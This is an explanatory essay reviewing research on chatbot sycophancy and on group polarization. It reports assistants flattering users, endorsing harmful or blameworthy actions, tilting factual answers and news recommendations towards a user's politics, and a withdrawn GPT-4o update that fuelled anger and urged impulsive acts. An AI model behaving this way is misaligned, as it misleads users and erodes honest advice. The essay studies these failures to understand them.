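# Whether chatbots entrench users' beliefs by echoing them back

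## What echoing a belief means, and how entrenchment would show

People now discuss their opinions with chatbots on a very large scale. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). A chatbot can respond to an opinion by restating it approvingly, and *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that this kind of validation may entrench what people already believe. Psychologists know a similar effect, called group polarization, from discussions among like-minded people, who tend to end up further in the direction they already leaned.

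A chatbot runs on a language model, which builds a reply one fragment of text at a time, computing how probable each possible next fragment is given the text so far. Developers have people rate or compare the model's replies, then adjust it to make the preferred kinds more probable. This can favour agreement if raters like hearing that they are right.

### Four replies to one opinion

Suppose a user types, "Our town should close Main Street to cars. The noise is awful and I never feel safe crossing it." Here are four replies a chatbot might give.

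- A neutral restatement: "So you'd like the town to close Main Street to cars, because of the noise and because you don't feel safe crossing."
- An affirming paraphrase: "You're absolutely right. With noise that awful and a crossing that never feels safe, the town should close Main Street to cars."
- One-sided support: "Closing it would also clean up the air, and people on foot can stop at a shop window in a way drivers can't. Cafés could put tables where the parking is now."
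- A balanced answer: "Closing it would cut the noise and make crossing easier. The traffic may move to the streets behind, though, and delivery vans and people who can't walk far would need some way in."

An affirming paraphrase, or echo, restates the user's view approvingly and adds no new fact or argument. The user learns nothing about Main Street from it. One-sided support does add facts or arguments, but it takes them mostly from the user's side. (The reply above never actually says that the user is right. Someone with only that reply to go on would still come away with three new reasons for the closure and none against.)

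Researchers tend to call both kinds of reply "sycophancy", but they also use the word for much else. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) mostly describe insincere praise of powerful people by someone who wants something from them. Research on language models has largely dropped the motive from the definition, because nobody can observe it, and kept the behaviour. This allowed the word to take on more meanings. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the label applied to agreement with false claims, excessive praise and the withholding of criticism. It also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 descriptions of model behaviour, and they differed considerably on which ones counted as sycophancy. Even the short definition in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions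 and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), "excessive agreement or flattery", covers two behaviours.

Echoing can be broadly defined as a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or favour the user's view more than the evidence warrants. It helps to distinguish tone, agreement and choice of content, because a reply can echo the user's view in any one of these ways without the others.

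Tone is the easiest thing to separate from agreement. A chatbot can disagree warmly ("What a thoughtful idea! I think it would be a mistake, though") or agree without any warmth ("Correct. Close it"). *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) bases its experiment on this distinction between demeanour (how the model says something) and stance (what it says). It compares four chatbots, each either complimentary or neutral in manner, and each either adapting to the user's opinion or staying even-handed. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead holds tone fixed. Its affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots received identical instructions on tone and conversational style, and differed only in how they were told to respond to the user's views.

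Agreement is harder to classify, because some of it is correct. When a question has a known answer, agreement can be sorted by checking the user's claim against that answer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, count a reply as genuine agreement if it repeats a user's true claim and as sycophantic agreement if it repeats a false one, such as 18 − 12 = 5. In their main tests, they use only questions the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer, to avoid mistaking ignorance for deference.

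The Main Street question has no established correct answer to check a reply against. For such cases, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling a reply sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have given a cue, such as an opinion; the reply must shift towards that cue; and the shift must make the reply less honest or less rigorous, for instance by letting a doubtful premise pass or leaving out relevant alternatives. Warmth and genuine agreement do not count against a reply. By this rule, the affirming paraphrase above is probably sycophantic, because it left out delivery vans and displaced traffic. The same wording would be fine in reply to a user who had just said that smoking causes cancer. Anyone can therefore recognise an echo from the form of the reply, but calling it sycophantic requires a judgement about what a fair reply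 would have contained.

Choice of content needs a different test, because a lopsided reply may only reflect lopsided evidence. If the case for closing Main Street is stronger, a fair adviser will give everybody more arguments for it than against. The sign of selection is that the content changes with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations across 30 kinds of decision, with each consideration favouring one direction or the other, and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. They could then check whether the same consideration came up more often with users who already leaned in the direction it favoured. The model rated agreement and flattery separately, on scales from 1 to 9.

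In an invented example, a chatbot brings up delivery vans with 60 of every 100 users who oppose closing Main Street, but with only 30 of every 100 who support it. The street is the same for both groups, so facts about it cannot explain the gap. The users' own messages might explain at least part of the gap, because opponents are more likely to mention vans before the chatbot does. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also checked the chatbot's first replies to standard opening messages that differed in the stated leaning.

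### Extremity, certainty and entrenchment

Suppose the user rates the closure from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly for). Extremity is the rating's distance from the midpoint, 50, so 20 and 80 are equally extreme. DeMarree, Petty and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty*, with ratings of +2 and −2 on a scale from −3 to 3.

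Certainty is how sure a person is that their view is right. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014) calls it a "metacognitive tag" on an attitude, meaning a judgement about the attitude, and it can change while the attitude stays the same. A resident who rates the closure at 55 may be quite sure that it is close to a toss-up, while another who rates it at 95 may change their mind at the first objection.

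A user's support for a plan and her certainty can also move in opposite directions. Suppose she first rates a full street closure at 85 and her certainty at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. She discusses the plan with a chatbot, hears about the vans, and settles on closing the street only at weekends, with deliveries before ten. She now rates a full closure at 68 and her certainty at 75.

| | Before | After |
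|---|---|---|
| Rating of the closure | 85 | 68 |
| Extremity (distance from 50) | 35 | 18 |
| Certainty | 40 | 75 |

A researcher who measured only how extreme her view was would correctly report that the conversation moderated it, while one who measured only her certainty would correctly report that she became more confident. Neither would yet know whether the conversation had entrenched her view.

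Entrenchment is a belief becoming harder to change by later evidence, so the direct way to test for it is to present some. Suppose two residents both rate the closure at 70 with a certainty of 60. Only one talks to a chatbot, and afterwards both give the same ratings as before. Both then read that shops in a similar town lost trade when its main street closed to cars. The rating of the resident who didn't talk to the chatbot drops to 55, while the other's drops only to 66. Something in the conversation made the second resident's belief harder to change, but the extremity and certainty ratings they gave before reading the evidence didn't show this.

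Most studies instead measure extremity or certainty straight after a conversation and treat it as a sign of entrenchment. This is reasonable, but both signs are indirect. Certainty has the better record in the psychology of attitudes. DeMarree and colleagues describe attitudes that people hold with certainty as more stable over time and more resistant to change. *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys* notes that the evidence on the stability of extreme views is mixed. Asking people again a month later doesn't establish entrenchment either. People may hold an unchallenged belief for years and then abandon it at the first good counterargument, so *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* distinguishes persistence over time from resistance to attack.

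*Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on how language models reason, uses "belief entrenchment" differently, to mean a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing leaning regardless of evidence. It measures this against a rule of probability theory that a reasoner's current belief should equal the belief they expect to hold later, averaged over everything they might learn.

E[later belief | present belief] = present belief

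Someone who is 70 percent sure that the closure would raise shop takings, and who is about to read a report on it, might expect a two-in-three chance of ending at 85 percent and a one-in-three chance of ending at 40. The average of these is 70, which matches the current belief, as it should. If such people predictably ended up above 70 whatever their reports contained, they would be updating incorrectly. This definition concerns the direction in which beliefs move, while the definition by resistance concerns how far later evidence can still move them, and a person could fail one test and pass the other.

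Becoming more confident is not a problem when the belief is true and the reasons are good. Suppose the user is 60 percent sure that Main Street had more accidents last year than the road by the river, and the chatbot gives her police figures that confirm it. Her confidence rises to 95 percent, and she is harder to talk out of the belief, but she is also better informed. Similarly, the resident whose confidence dropped only four points might have learned from the chatbot about five other towns where trade went up, which would make a small drop the sensible response to one bad report.

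When a question has an answer, researchers therefore have to measure accuracy, meaning how close a belief is to the truth, as well as certainty. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) sets out to analyse the troubling case in which a person grows more certain of a wrong hypothesis without getting closer to the right one. An echo contains no new facts about Main Street, so it can't by itself justify a jump in certainty. Whether the town should close the street depends partly on what its residents value. Researchers can't score those values for accuracy, but they can check the claims about noise, accidents and trade that support the opinion.

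### Compared with what?

An experiment on chatbots reports a difference between groups, and the meaning of that difference depends on the comparison group. The invented averages below show how extreme people's views might be at the end of a study in which everyone started with similar views.

| Group | Average extremity at the end |
|---|---|
| Chatbot instructed to agree | 25 |
| Chatbot instructed to stay neutral | 20 |
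| Chatbot instructed to disagree | 15 |
| Baseline chatbot | 21 |
| No chatbot | 25 |

The people who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended exactly where they would have been without it. The whole ten-point gap between the two groups arose because the disagreeing chatbot pulled people towards the middle. Someone who ran only these two chatbots would find the same gap and might well conclude that agreeable chatbots make people more extreme. The gap does show that a chatbot's stance matters, but it can't show which of the two chatbots caused it.

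Replacing the disagreeing chatbot with a neutral one helps because it removes the active challenge, which is why Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot to isolate the effect of affirmation. But they instructed it to present multiple perspectives without taking a side, and reading several perspectives may well moderate a person's views. In the invented table, this moderating effect accounts for the whole five-point gap.

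A baseline chatbot has no instruction to agree or disagree, and researchers mean it to resemble the chatbots the public uses. Comparing it with the agreeing chatbot shows the effect of making an ordinary product agree more. The baseline may already be somewhat sycophantic, so a small difference between the two could mean either that agreement has little effect or that the baseline already agreed a lot.

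Researchers need a no-chat control, a group that doesn't talk to a chatbot, to tell whether talking to one changed anything overall. Comparing each person's answers before and after the conversation isn't enough, because answers can change without it. Very extreme answers are partly due to chance, so people who first say 95 will tend to say something a little lower when asked again, and some will have reconsidered on their own. People in the control group answer the same questions and show the same drift, so researchers can subtract it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's design, participants first state which way they are leaning on a decision. They are then randomly assigned to no conversation, a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one before making their final choice.

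Participants who chat spend longer on the topic than those in a no-chat control group (between two and a half and four extra minutes in that experiment), so some of the chatbot's apparent influence could come from the additional time spent thinking. This comparison also can't show whether the chatbot did better or worse than a friend or a web search would have done, which for many users is the realistic alternative.

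The question is then whether talking with an echoing chatbot leaves people less open to later evidence than they would otherwise have been, and whether anything they learned in the conversation justifies the change.

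## How often assistants hand users' views back, and why

Echoing can affect many people only if ordinary assistants do it without special instructions. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven language models for this between March and August 2025. Four were commercial models from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google, and the other seven, from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, can be downloaded by anyone. The researchers gave each model three sets of prompts and counted how often it endorsed something the user had done or was considering.

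### Advice, quarrels and bad ideas

The first set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from either a professional advice columnist or a highly rated Reddit commenter. OpenAI's model GPT-4o sorted all the answers by whether they explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly did not endorse it, or took no explicit stand. The endorsement rate excludes answers that took no stand.

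endorsement rate = endorsing answers / (endorsing answers + non-endorsing answers)

Of the human answers, 369 endorsed the action and 574 did not, an endorsement rate of 39 percent. The models' rates ranged from 77 percent (Mistral-7B) to 94 percent (DeepSeek-V3).

Cheng and colleagues summarise this by writing that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the figure is a gap in percentage points. The models endorsed the user 87 percent of the time on average, more than twice the human rate of 39 percent. An increase of 49 percent over the human rate would have put them at 58 percent. The abstract gives the gap as 49 points, and the results for the advice questions give it as 48.

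The size of the gap also depends on leaving out noncommittal answers, which were the majority for both people and models. An earlier version of the paper gives the counts for each model, so readers can add those answers back.

| Share of all answers to the advice questions | People | Average of the eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorse the action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly do not endorse it | 19% | 3% |
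| Take no explicit stand | 69% | 72% |

The models still endorse twice as often on this count, but the gap shrinks from 48 points to 13. The more striking difference is in disapproval. People withheld their endorsement openly in about one answer in five, and the models in about one in thirty. Someone who asked one of these models for advice would often have got no applause, but would very rarely have met an objection. (Reddit's voters may like bluntness, so a user's own friends might object less than these commenters did.)

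The second set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault and asked each model for a verdict. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park after finding no bins. Readers said visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o absolved the poster and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

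The human baseline is zero only because the researchers selected posts that readers had condemned. A model that made mistakes in both directions would also absolve some of these posters, but it couldn't wrongly condemn any because the set contains no blameless ones. Some of the 51 percent may therefore be ordinary error. It's still a very high rate for a question with two possible answers, about the same as random guessing would produce.

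The third set held 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, dishonest or irresponsible, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the action in 47 percent of the replies in which they took a stand. Rates ranged from 22 percent for Qwen to 71 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a much wider spread than on the advice questions. This set has no human comparison. GPT-5's rate of 57 percent rests on only 502 replies, because it took an explicit stand on fewer than one statement in ten.

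### Political opinions

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots agree with users' political opinions, which is different from endorsing their actions. One language model posed as a user and argued with either ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, or Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The simulated user had one of five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and one of three manners (cranky, curious or sympathetic). It argued for its positions on immigration, elections and vaccines without naming its ideology. The researchers ran each combination of identity and manner 100 times.

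They measured whether the chatbot came to agree with the user, which news sources it recommended, and how confident it was about matters of fact.

For the first, the researchers told the simulated user to win the chatbot over. It ended the conversation with one codeword if it judged it had succeeded and another if it judged the case hopeless. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged on the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. As a check, the researchers turned each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the two speakers' messages. The chatbots' replies were closer in meaning to the user's messages than were replies taken from other conversations on the same topic with the same identity.

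Both are imperfect measures of agreement. The simulated user was judging whether its own argument had succeeded, and could have mistaken a polite concession for success. A detailed rebuttal also resembles the message it rebuts. Some of the positions deserved agreement, too. The centrist user held that American elections are generally secure. One of the conservative users held that health authorities had damaged trust with inconsistent messaging, and a fair-minded partner might well grant that. But fairness can't easily explain why the same chatbots moved towards opposite sides. They tended to agree both with users who called immigrants a net benefit to the country and with users who held that mass immigration mainly serves corporations and elites.

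Grok's news recommendations also followed the user's politics. Of the five user identities, the one furthest to the left received 60 percent of the recommendations for left-wing outlets, and the one furthest to the right received 52 percent of those for right-wing outlets. Each would have received about 20 percent if Grok had ignored ideology. This is closer to one-sided support than to an echo, because the user gets new material selected to suit them.

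The third measure is the most convincing, because the researchers asked the same questions after every conversation. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a plain no in more than 85 percent of cases after talking to a centrist or liberal user, but in only about 60 to 70 percent after talking to the user furthest to the right. In the remaining cases it typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigators had found no evidence. Its answers about whether vaccines do more harm than good, and about the main cause of global warming, hardly varied with the user. The chatbot seems to have adjusted its answers only where there was room to hedge.

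Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, since simulated users express their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. So they looked for the same tendency in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English-language conversations between real people and ChatGPT. They drew up 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored each side of a conversation from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). They excluded users who had asked for a particular political perspective. Across 7,674 political conversations, when the user's score was one point higher, the chatbot's was 0.32 points higher on average. The figure was the same when they compared conversations on the same topic, and rose to 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same user.

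This shows that the simulated users didn't create the whole pattern. But it is weak evidence of agreement, because a reply may copy "illegal immigrant" from the question and still disagree with everything else in it. The logs also come from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study didn't measure any person's beliefs, since the main experiment used simulated users and the chat logs record what people typed but not whether they changed their minds.

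### How training rewards agreement

Developers build an assistant in stages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a model that has learned to predict text, trains it on examples of ideal replies, and then adjusts it based on how well its own replies score.

Some of the scores come from human preferences, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, people see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score, r. The probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference between the two scores.

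P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model then stands in for the people, who couldn't possibly read the huge number of replies that training requires. The developers adjust the assistant to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. If β is the strength of the penalty, fully optimised training changes the odds of the two replies like this:

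odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters pick an echo over a balanced answer 60 times in 100. The reward model will then score the echo about 0.41 higher. If the assistant was equally likely to give either reply before training, it will give the echo 88 percent of the time afterwards with β at 0.2, and 98 percent of the time with β at 0.1. A mild preference among raters can thus become a nearly fixed habit in the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of rater bias that makes the learned reward favour agreement over correctness. In its experiments, the bias in the reward predicted which way the model's behaviour drifted.

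Raters do seem to prefer replies that match their views. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), they found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Raters can do this without valuing flattery above truth, because a rater who holds a false belief will honestly judge a correction to be mistaken.

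The best-known failure of this kind came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

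OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on users' approval, which was part of what had pushed the model too far. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up signal contributed by itself.

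Withdrawing the update returned users to a model that already agreed with them often. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update, and found an endorsement rate of 91 percent on the advice questions.

### Agreement before preference training

If raters' preferences were the main cause, sycophancy should be low until developers train on those preferences, and then jump. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the percentage of answers that match the user's view.

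| Model | After learning to predict text | After training on example replies | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 72 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72 | 85 | 92 | 94 |

A model with fixed opinions would match about half of the users if their views were evenly split. All three models scored well above that even before they were trained as assistants. A plausible reason is that text usually stays consistent with an opinion stated earlier in it, so a model that predicts text well will do the same. Training on example replies then raised the score in every model, but preference training made a clear difference only in Tülu. Across the three models and three tests of sycophancy, preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of only 4.2 percentage points in those four.

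This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that assistants agree because raters taught them to. But raters' preferences may still contribute. These models are small, and their developers didn't train them on feedback from hundreds of millions of users, so preferences could matter more in a commercial product. Preferences can also enter earlier in training. OpenAI notes that existing models write some of its example replies. If preference training had already made those models agreeable, their successors would learn agreement from the examples. The GPT-4o episode also suggests that changing the reward can make an already agreeable model much more so.

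Some of the disagreement about causes may come from the measurements. Another common test counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. SmolLM3's rate on this test fell from 66 to 43 percent during training, while its tendency to match users' opinions rose. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that such tests conflate how strongly the user's claim influences the model with how confident the model was in its answer to begin with. A model that was unsure of its answer will abandon it under slight pressure. Later training mostly changes that initial confidence, so a falling rate needn't mean that the model has become less deferential.

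### Newer models

OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. An audit of Google's models suggests that newer versions aren't always less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Gemini between October 2025 and January 2026, using 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy. A language model scored the replies from 1 (neutral, or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic validation of a false or harmful premise). Without added instructions, the 2.0 models averaged 1.90 and the 2.5 models 2.64. Gemini 3.0 improved on 2.5, but only to about the level of 2.0. Averaged over all the test conditions, some of which included instructions against sycophancy, the best 3.0 model scored 1.42 and the best 2.0 model 1.43.

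Scores depended heavily on the kind of prompt. Demands for praise of the user's intelligence averaged 3.27, while requests for help with something unethical averaged 1.72. A safety check that measures only whether the model refused a bad request would miss most cases of the first kind, because a request for praise contains nothing to refuse.

The judge in this audit, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested and got the lowest score. Despite this apparently serious conflict of interest, Gemini was if anything the stricter judge, since Keough found that DeepSeek, a model from another company, gave scores 0.34 points lower on average. The human check is weaker because the five raters were Keough, three of his relatives and one other person he knew. The comparison between generations is more trustworthy than any single score. Gemini 3.0 is the newest model that any of these audits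 identifies by version, so the figures may not hold for the assistants people use at the end of 2026.

### When agreement is the right answer

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, even if the model has to change its answer to do so. Suppose a model says 17 × 6 is 112, the user objects that it's 102, and the model then agrees. A test that counted all changed answers would record this as a failure. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguished "progressive" changes (wrong to right) from "regressive" changes (right to wrong), and scored only the regressive ones.

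When a question has no answer to check against, researchers can test for sycophancy by changing who is asking and keeping the facts the same. ELEPHANT, another benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, pairs 1,591 quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole with retellings from the other party's side. A model may reasonably absolve either person, but if it absolves whichever one is asking, it is responding to the asker and not to the quarrel. Models do this, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), which cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues. This pattern is much better evidence of sycophancy than a high rate of agreement, which could just mean that most of the users were right.

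The same test would be unfair on a matter of taste, where a good answer should change with the person. Someone who loves slow, sad films and asks for another should get a film of that kind. But the answer should reflect the user's own taste. Bisbee and colleagues also had their simulated users ask for restaurants, and 39 percent of ChatGPT's recommendations for health-food places went to the user furthest to the left, about twice what an even split would give. The instructions for that user covered immigration, vaccines and elections, but not food.

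## How discussion among like-minded people makes them more extreme

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. He asked people to advise imaginary characters, such as an engineer who could leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. Each person marked the lowest chance of success at which the engineer should take the new job, then discussed the case with a few others. After the discussion people usually accepted worse odds, a change researchers called the risky shift.

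The name "risky shift" turned out to be too narrow, because discussion made people more cautious on some dilemmas. In one, a father of two with no savings was thinking of selling his life insurance to buy a speculative stock. People leaned towards caution before discussing the case and became more cautious afterwards. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in political attitudes in 1969. French students already liked President de Gaulle and liked him more after discussing him, while those who discussed Americans came to like them less. Moscovici and Zavalloni called this group polarization. According to *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995), more than 200 studies have found it in groups whose members all lean the same way.

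In a later experiment in Colorado, reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie had people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples with one another. People from mostly conservative Colorado Springs did the same. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the two sides ended further apart. Within each group, people also agreed more than before.

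That last result is a separate effect, which *Deliberative Distortions?* calls homogenization. The two effects usually occur together, which can hide how individuals change. Suppose five supporters of closing Main Street rate the idea at 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 before a discussion, and at 74, 75, 76, 77 and 78 after it. The average has risen from 70 to 76, but the supporter who started at 80 has become slightly less keen.

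People seem to be poor judges of how much talking with like-minded people changes their attitudes. In the two experiments in *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion*, participants spent fifteen minutes discussing presidential candidates with four to six people who shared their preference. Their attitudes became more extreme, but they underestimated the change because they misremembered their initial attitudes. Measuring such a change therefore requires asking people's opinions before the conversation, not just asking afterward whether it changed their minds.

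The shifts are often modest. Brauer and colleagues put 140 students at the University of Colorado into 35 groups of four who leaned the same way on five political issues, such as national health care and legalizing marijuana. Each group also discussed a sixth issue on which its members disagreed, because students in trials who agreed about everything soon noticed and stopped taking the exercise seriously. The students met in pairs for fifteen one-minute exchanges, in which each spoke about an issue for half a minute while the other only listened. Afterwards everyone rated ten issues on a 29-point scale, so extremity could run from 0 to 14. After an adjustment for the students' first ratings, extremity averaged 5.81 on the five issues they had discussed and agreed on, and 4.84 on the four they hadn't discussed, a difference of about one point after fifteen minutes of talk spread over six issues.

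### New arguments

The simplest explanation is that people learn from each other, but mostly hear arguments for the side they already favor. For example, three residents who support closing Main Street to cars might each know two arguments for the closure that the others don't, while all three know the same argument against it. If every argument counts equally, each resident starts with a balance of +1.

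| | Arguments for | Arguments against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before | less noise, safer crossing | deliveries | +1 |
| Ben, before | cleaner air, easier window-shopping | deliveries | +1 |
| Carla, before | café tables, room for a market | deliveries | +1 |
| All three, after | all six | deliveries | +5 |

Once the three supporters have pooled what they know, each has six arguments for the closure and one against, a balance of +5. Each now has good reason to favour the closure more than before, though nobody has flattered anyone or given in to pressure. But opponents of the closure might know of five further objections, such as the traffic that would move to the streets behind. If so, the full list has six arguments on each side, a balance of 0, and the discussion has moved all three supporters further from that balance.

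Discussion would have had no effect if Ana, Ben and Carla had all known the same two arguments for the closure, because pooling them would have left everyone at +1. On this account, the shift depends on how many arguments are new to the listener. Its size also depends on how people weigh the arguments together. If each of the three had known a different objection, they would have ended with six arguments for and three against. Someone who counts the difference would move from +1 to +3, but someone who goes by the proportion would not move, because two-thirds of the arguments favoured the closure both before and after.

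Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur tested this explanation in the 1970s. They exposed people to new arguments without revealing where the other group members stood, and attitudes still shifted. In other work, the number of arguments and the side they favoured predicted the size of the shift. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), Burnstein and Vinokur maintained that arguments alone could explain the shift. Their critics Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron thought that people also wanted to compare well with others, and that arguments helped them act on that wish.

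Both theories predict that a group whose members all lean the same way will become more extreme. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, that used evenly divided groups to test the theories against each other. If people take their cues from those on their own side, the two camps should move further apart. If they respond to arguments, the camps should move closer together, since each knows things the other doesn't. The gap between the camps narrowed dramatically. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison.

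The narrowing between the camps is stronger evidence against the comparison theory than for the arguments theory, because an ordinary wish to get along could also have brought them together. But people moved together less on popular topics, which supports the arguments theory, as one would expect this if they had already heard most of what the other side had to say.

### Comparison with others

The comparison theory assumes that many people want to be a little better than average, including in their opinions. A resident who rates the closure at 70 may consider herself unusually progressive about cars. When she finds that her neighbours rate it at 70 and 75, she no longer stands out, and has to move to 80 to be ahead of them again. If the neighbours do the same, the average rises.

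This is different from conformity, which by itself would only draw people towards the average. In Solomon Asch's experiments, recounted in Sunstein's *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. They normally erred less than 1 percent of the time, but in the rounds where everyone else in the room chose a wrong line, they erred 36.8 percent of the time. Such pressure can explain why the members of a group come to agree, but not why they agree on something more extreme than their starting average, unless the extreme members exert more pressure than the others.

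In the best test of whether people shift only because they hear new arguments, David Myers showed people how others had answered the same dilemmas, without any discussion or reasons. Seeing the answers made people accept more risk on dilemmas where they leaned towards risk, and made them more cautious where they leaned towards caution. The shifts were usually smaller than after a lively discussion, but new arguments from other people can't have caused them because nobody offered any.

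Supporters of the arguments theory could still reply that people infer reasons from other people's answers. Someone who learns that most people would take the engineer's risk may wonder why, and think of a few arguments for it herself. Similarly, the second experiment in *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* suggests that people admire an extreme choice because it implies that the person making it has persuasive reasons.

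By the 1980s most researchers had stopped trying to choose between the two theories. Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed the evidence for both in 1976, and in 1986 Daniel Isenberg combined results from both camps and concluded that both processes were at work. Arguments seem to matter more on questions of fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and comparison on questions of value, such as how long the sentence should be. In *Ambiguity as a Mediator of Choice Shift Processes*, Hale (1984) proposed that the ambiguity of the situation also matters.

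### Shared identity

According to self-categorization theory, people who think of themselves as members of a group adopt the position they see as typical of it, rather than trying to outdo their companions. The typical position depends on who the outsiders are. It is the position of the member with the highest ratio of average distance from the outsiders to average distance from the other members.

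Suppose four residents rate the closure at 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and think of themselves as opposed to a shopkeepers' association whose members all say 2. The residents' ratios are 1.5, 3, 3.75 and 3, so the resident at 7 is the most typical, although the group's average is 6.5. If the residents instead compare themselves with a cyclists' club whose members all say 10, the resident at 6 has the highest ratio. The group should therefore become keener on the closure when it compares itself with the shopkeepers and less keen when it compares itself with the cyclists, even though its members start with the same opinions and arguments in both cases.

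Michael Hogg, John Turner and Graham Davidson predicted in 1990 that a group facing a riskier rival would move towards caution, a group facing a more cautious one would move towards risk, and a group with rivals on both sides would settle on its own average. Such a reversal would be the ideal test of the shared identity theory, because neither of the older theories obviously predicts it. They had people answer risky, neutral and cautious dilemmas before and after forming a group view. The participants converged on a norm that was riskier than their average on the risky items and more cautious on the cautious ones. This agrees with the theory, but the pooling of arguments predicts the same pattern on such items, so the experiment is weaker evidence for shared identity than Myers's is for comparison.

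### Repeating one's own view

These explanations all concern what people hear from others or know about others, but in a discussion people also speak, often making the same point several times. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) found in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity* that stating an attitude repeatedly makes it more extreme, even with no group present. Abraham Tesser had earlier found that thinking about something at length has a similar effect. Brauer and colleagues suggest that in both cases people pay more and more attention to whatever fits their overall view and gradually stop considering the rest.

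In ordinary conversation, the people who talk most about a subject usually hear most about it too, so the effects of speaking and listening are hard to separate. In the Colorado experiment, Brauer and colleagues separated them by scheduling one-minute meetings so that a student might speak about one issue six times and hear about it twice, but speak about another twice and hear about it five times. Across students and issues, the correlation between how often students spoke about an issue and how often they heard about it was only 0.06.

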